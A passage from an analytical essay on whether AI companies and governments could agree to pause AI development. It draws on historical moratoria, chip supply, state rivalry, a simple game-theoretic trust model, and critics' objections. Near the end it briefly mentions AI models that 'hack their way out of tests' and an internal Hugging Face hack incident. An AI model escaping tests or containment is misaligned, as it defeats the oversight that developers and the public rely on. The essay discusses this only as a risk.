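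Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers consider Anthropic's change to the policy a broken commitment, and that some now think all AI companies' safety promises are worthless. If competitors agree, they have less reason to trust a future promise to pause. However, Anthropic changed the policy openly before facing the situation it feared, and six months later it paused part of its training though no pledge required it to. The change fits the prediction that promises weaken as they become harder to keep. It also suggests that stating a condition in advance does little good if nobody can measure whether it has been met.

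### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Private capital creates pressure against restraint. Berg's colleagues had grants to protect and a few stood to gain patents, but much more money is at stake in AI. Axios estimated that about 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to AI in the summer of 2026. Investors can also punish candour, and Jackson saw signs that they were reacting badly to news of safety problems.

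**The small number of leading companies** makes restraint easier. If each of three companies has an independent 80 percent chance of complying, a joint pause has a 51 percent chance of holding, compared with 7 percent for twelve companies. The chance falls if one includes the Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, and nobody can recall a model once people have copies.

**Scarce chips** could also help, because one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. Researchers in 1974 similarly depended on Cohen for the plasmid they needed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed limiting construction instead, through a moratorium on new AI data centres (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). But Favaro and Clark warn that training runs are "far easier to conceal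 than missile silos". An inspector who found a large data centre might not be able to tell whether its chips were training a new model or serving customers. Limits on chips will also become less effective as companies learn to do more with fewer of them.

**Rivalry between states** makes pauses less likely and secrecy more likely. Bengio compares the present with 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree with allies to keep discoveries secret than to agree with rivals to stop research.

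**AI that speeds up its own development** gives people more reason to want a joint slowdown, but it also makes a company lose more by stopping alone. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At double speed, a company that stops alone for two months gives up what used to be four months of progress.

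In the two-team example, these effects can cancel out. If greater danger raises the value of mutual restraint from 5 to 7, and nothing else changes, the trust each team needs in the other falls from 50 percent to 25. But if faster progress also lowers the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −2, holding back is worth 7*p* − 2(1 − *p*), while racing is still worth 1 + 3*p*. These are equal at *p* = 1/2, so the required trust returns to 50 percent.

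Speed also leaves less time to negotiate. Favaro and Clark point out that countries took decades to build the inspection systems and the trust behind earlier arms control treaties.

### The case against a pause

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the administration's argument that China would not pause. He added in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. Lewis Strauss made a similar prediction about the Soviet Union in 1949 and was probably right. This is a good argument against a pause by the United States alone, but it is weaker against a joint pause, which Coxon and others had asked for. The administration was itself planning a September summit with President Xi Jinping on AI risk, according to Fortune (2026).

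Other opponents doubt that anyone could enforce a joint pause. Their case is strong today, since even the companies that want a way to verify a pause agree that none exists yet. It is harder to say whether engineers could build one in a year or two. A pause that only honest developers observed could also leave the least careful ones in the lead.

Enforcing limits could itself do harm. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes how American law after 1945 made entire categories of nuclear research secret by default, which cut off legitimate research and gave officials a way to silence critics. A government that could stop every large training run might gain similar power over researchers. But the essay also argues that voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been enough, especially once a technology has left the laboratory. It favours broad public oversight, such as residents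 of Cambridge, Massachusetts, exercised over recombinant DNA.

Some critics reject the premise behind calls for restraint. The Internet Governance Project (2026) complained that people who once predicted human extinction had retreated to predicting the end of all jobs, while American unemployment was only 4.3 percent. That rate is fair evidence against claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but it has little bearing on whether companies can control models that hack their way out of tests.

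Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered a more developed alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect rapid progress, but think its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, stopping training would do less good than preparing hospitals, courts and computer networks for the models that already exist.

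Their argument is strongest for harms that spread as people adopt AI. It is weaker for accidents inside the companies, such as the Hugging Face hack, which happened before any customer had to adopt anything. Resilience and a slowdown can also go together. Altman said on a podcast in the summer of 2026 that companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".
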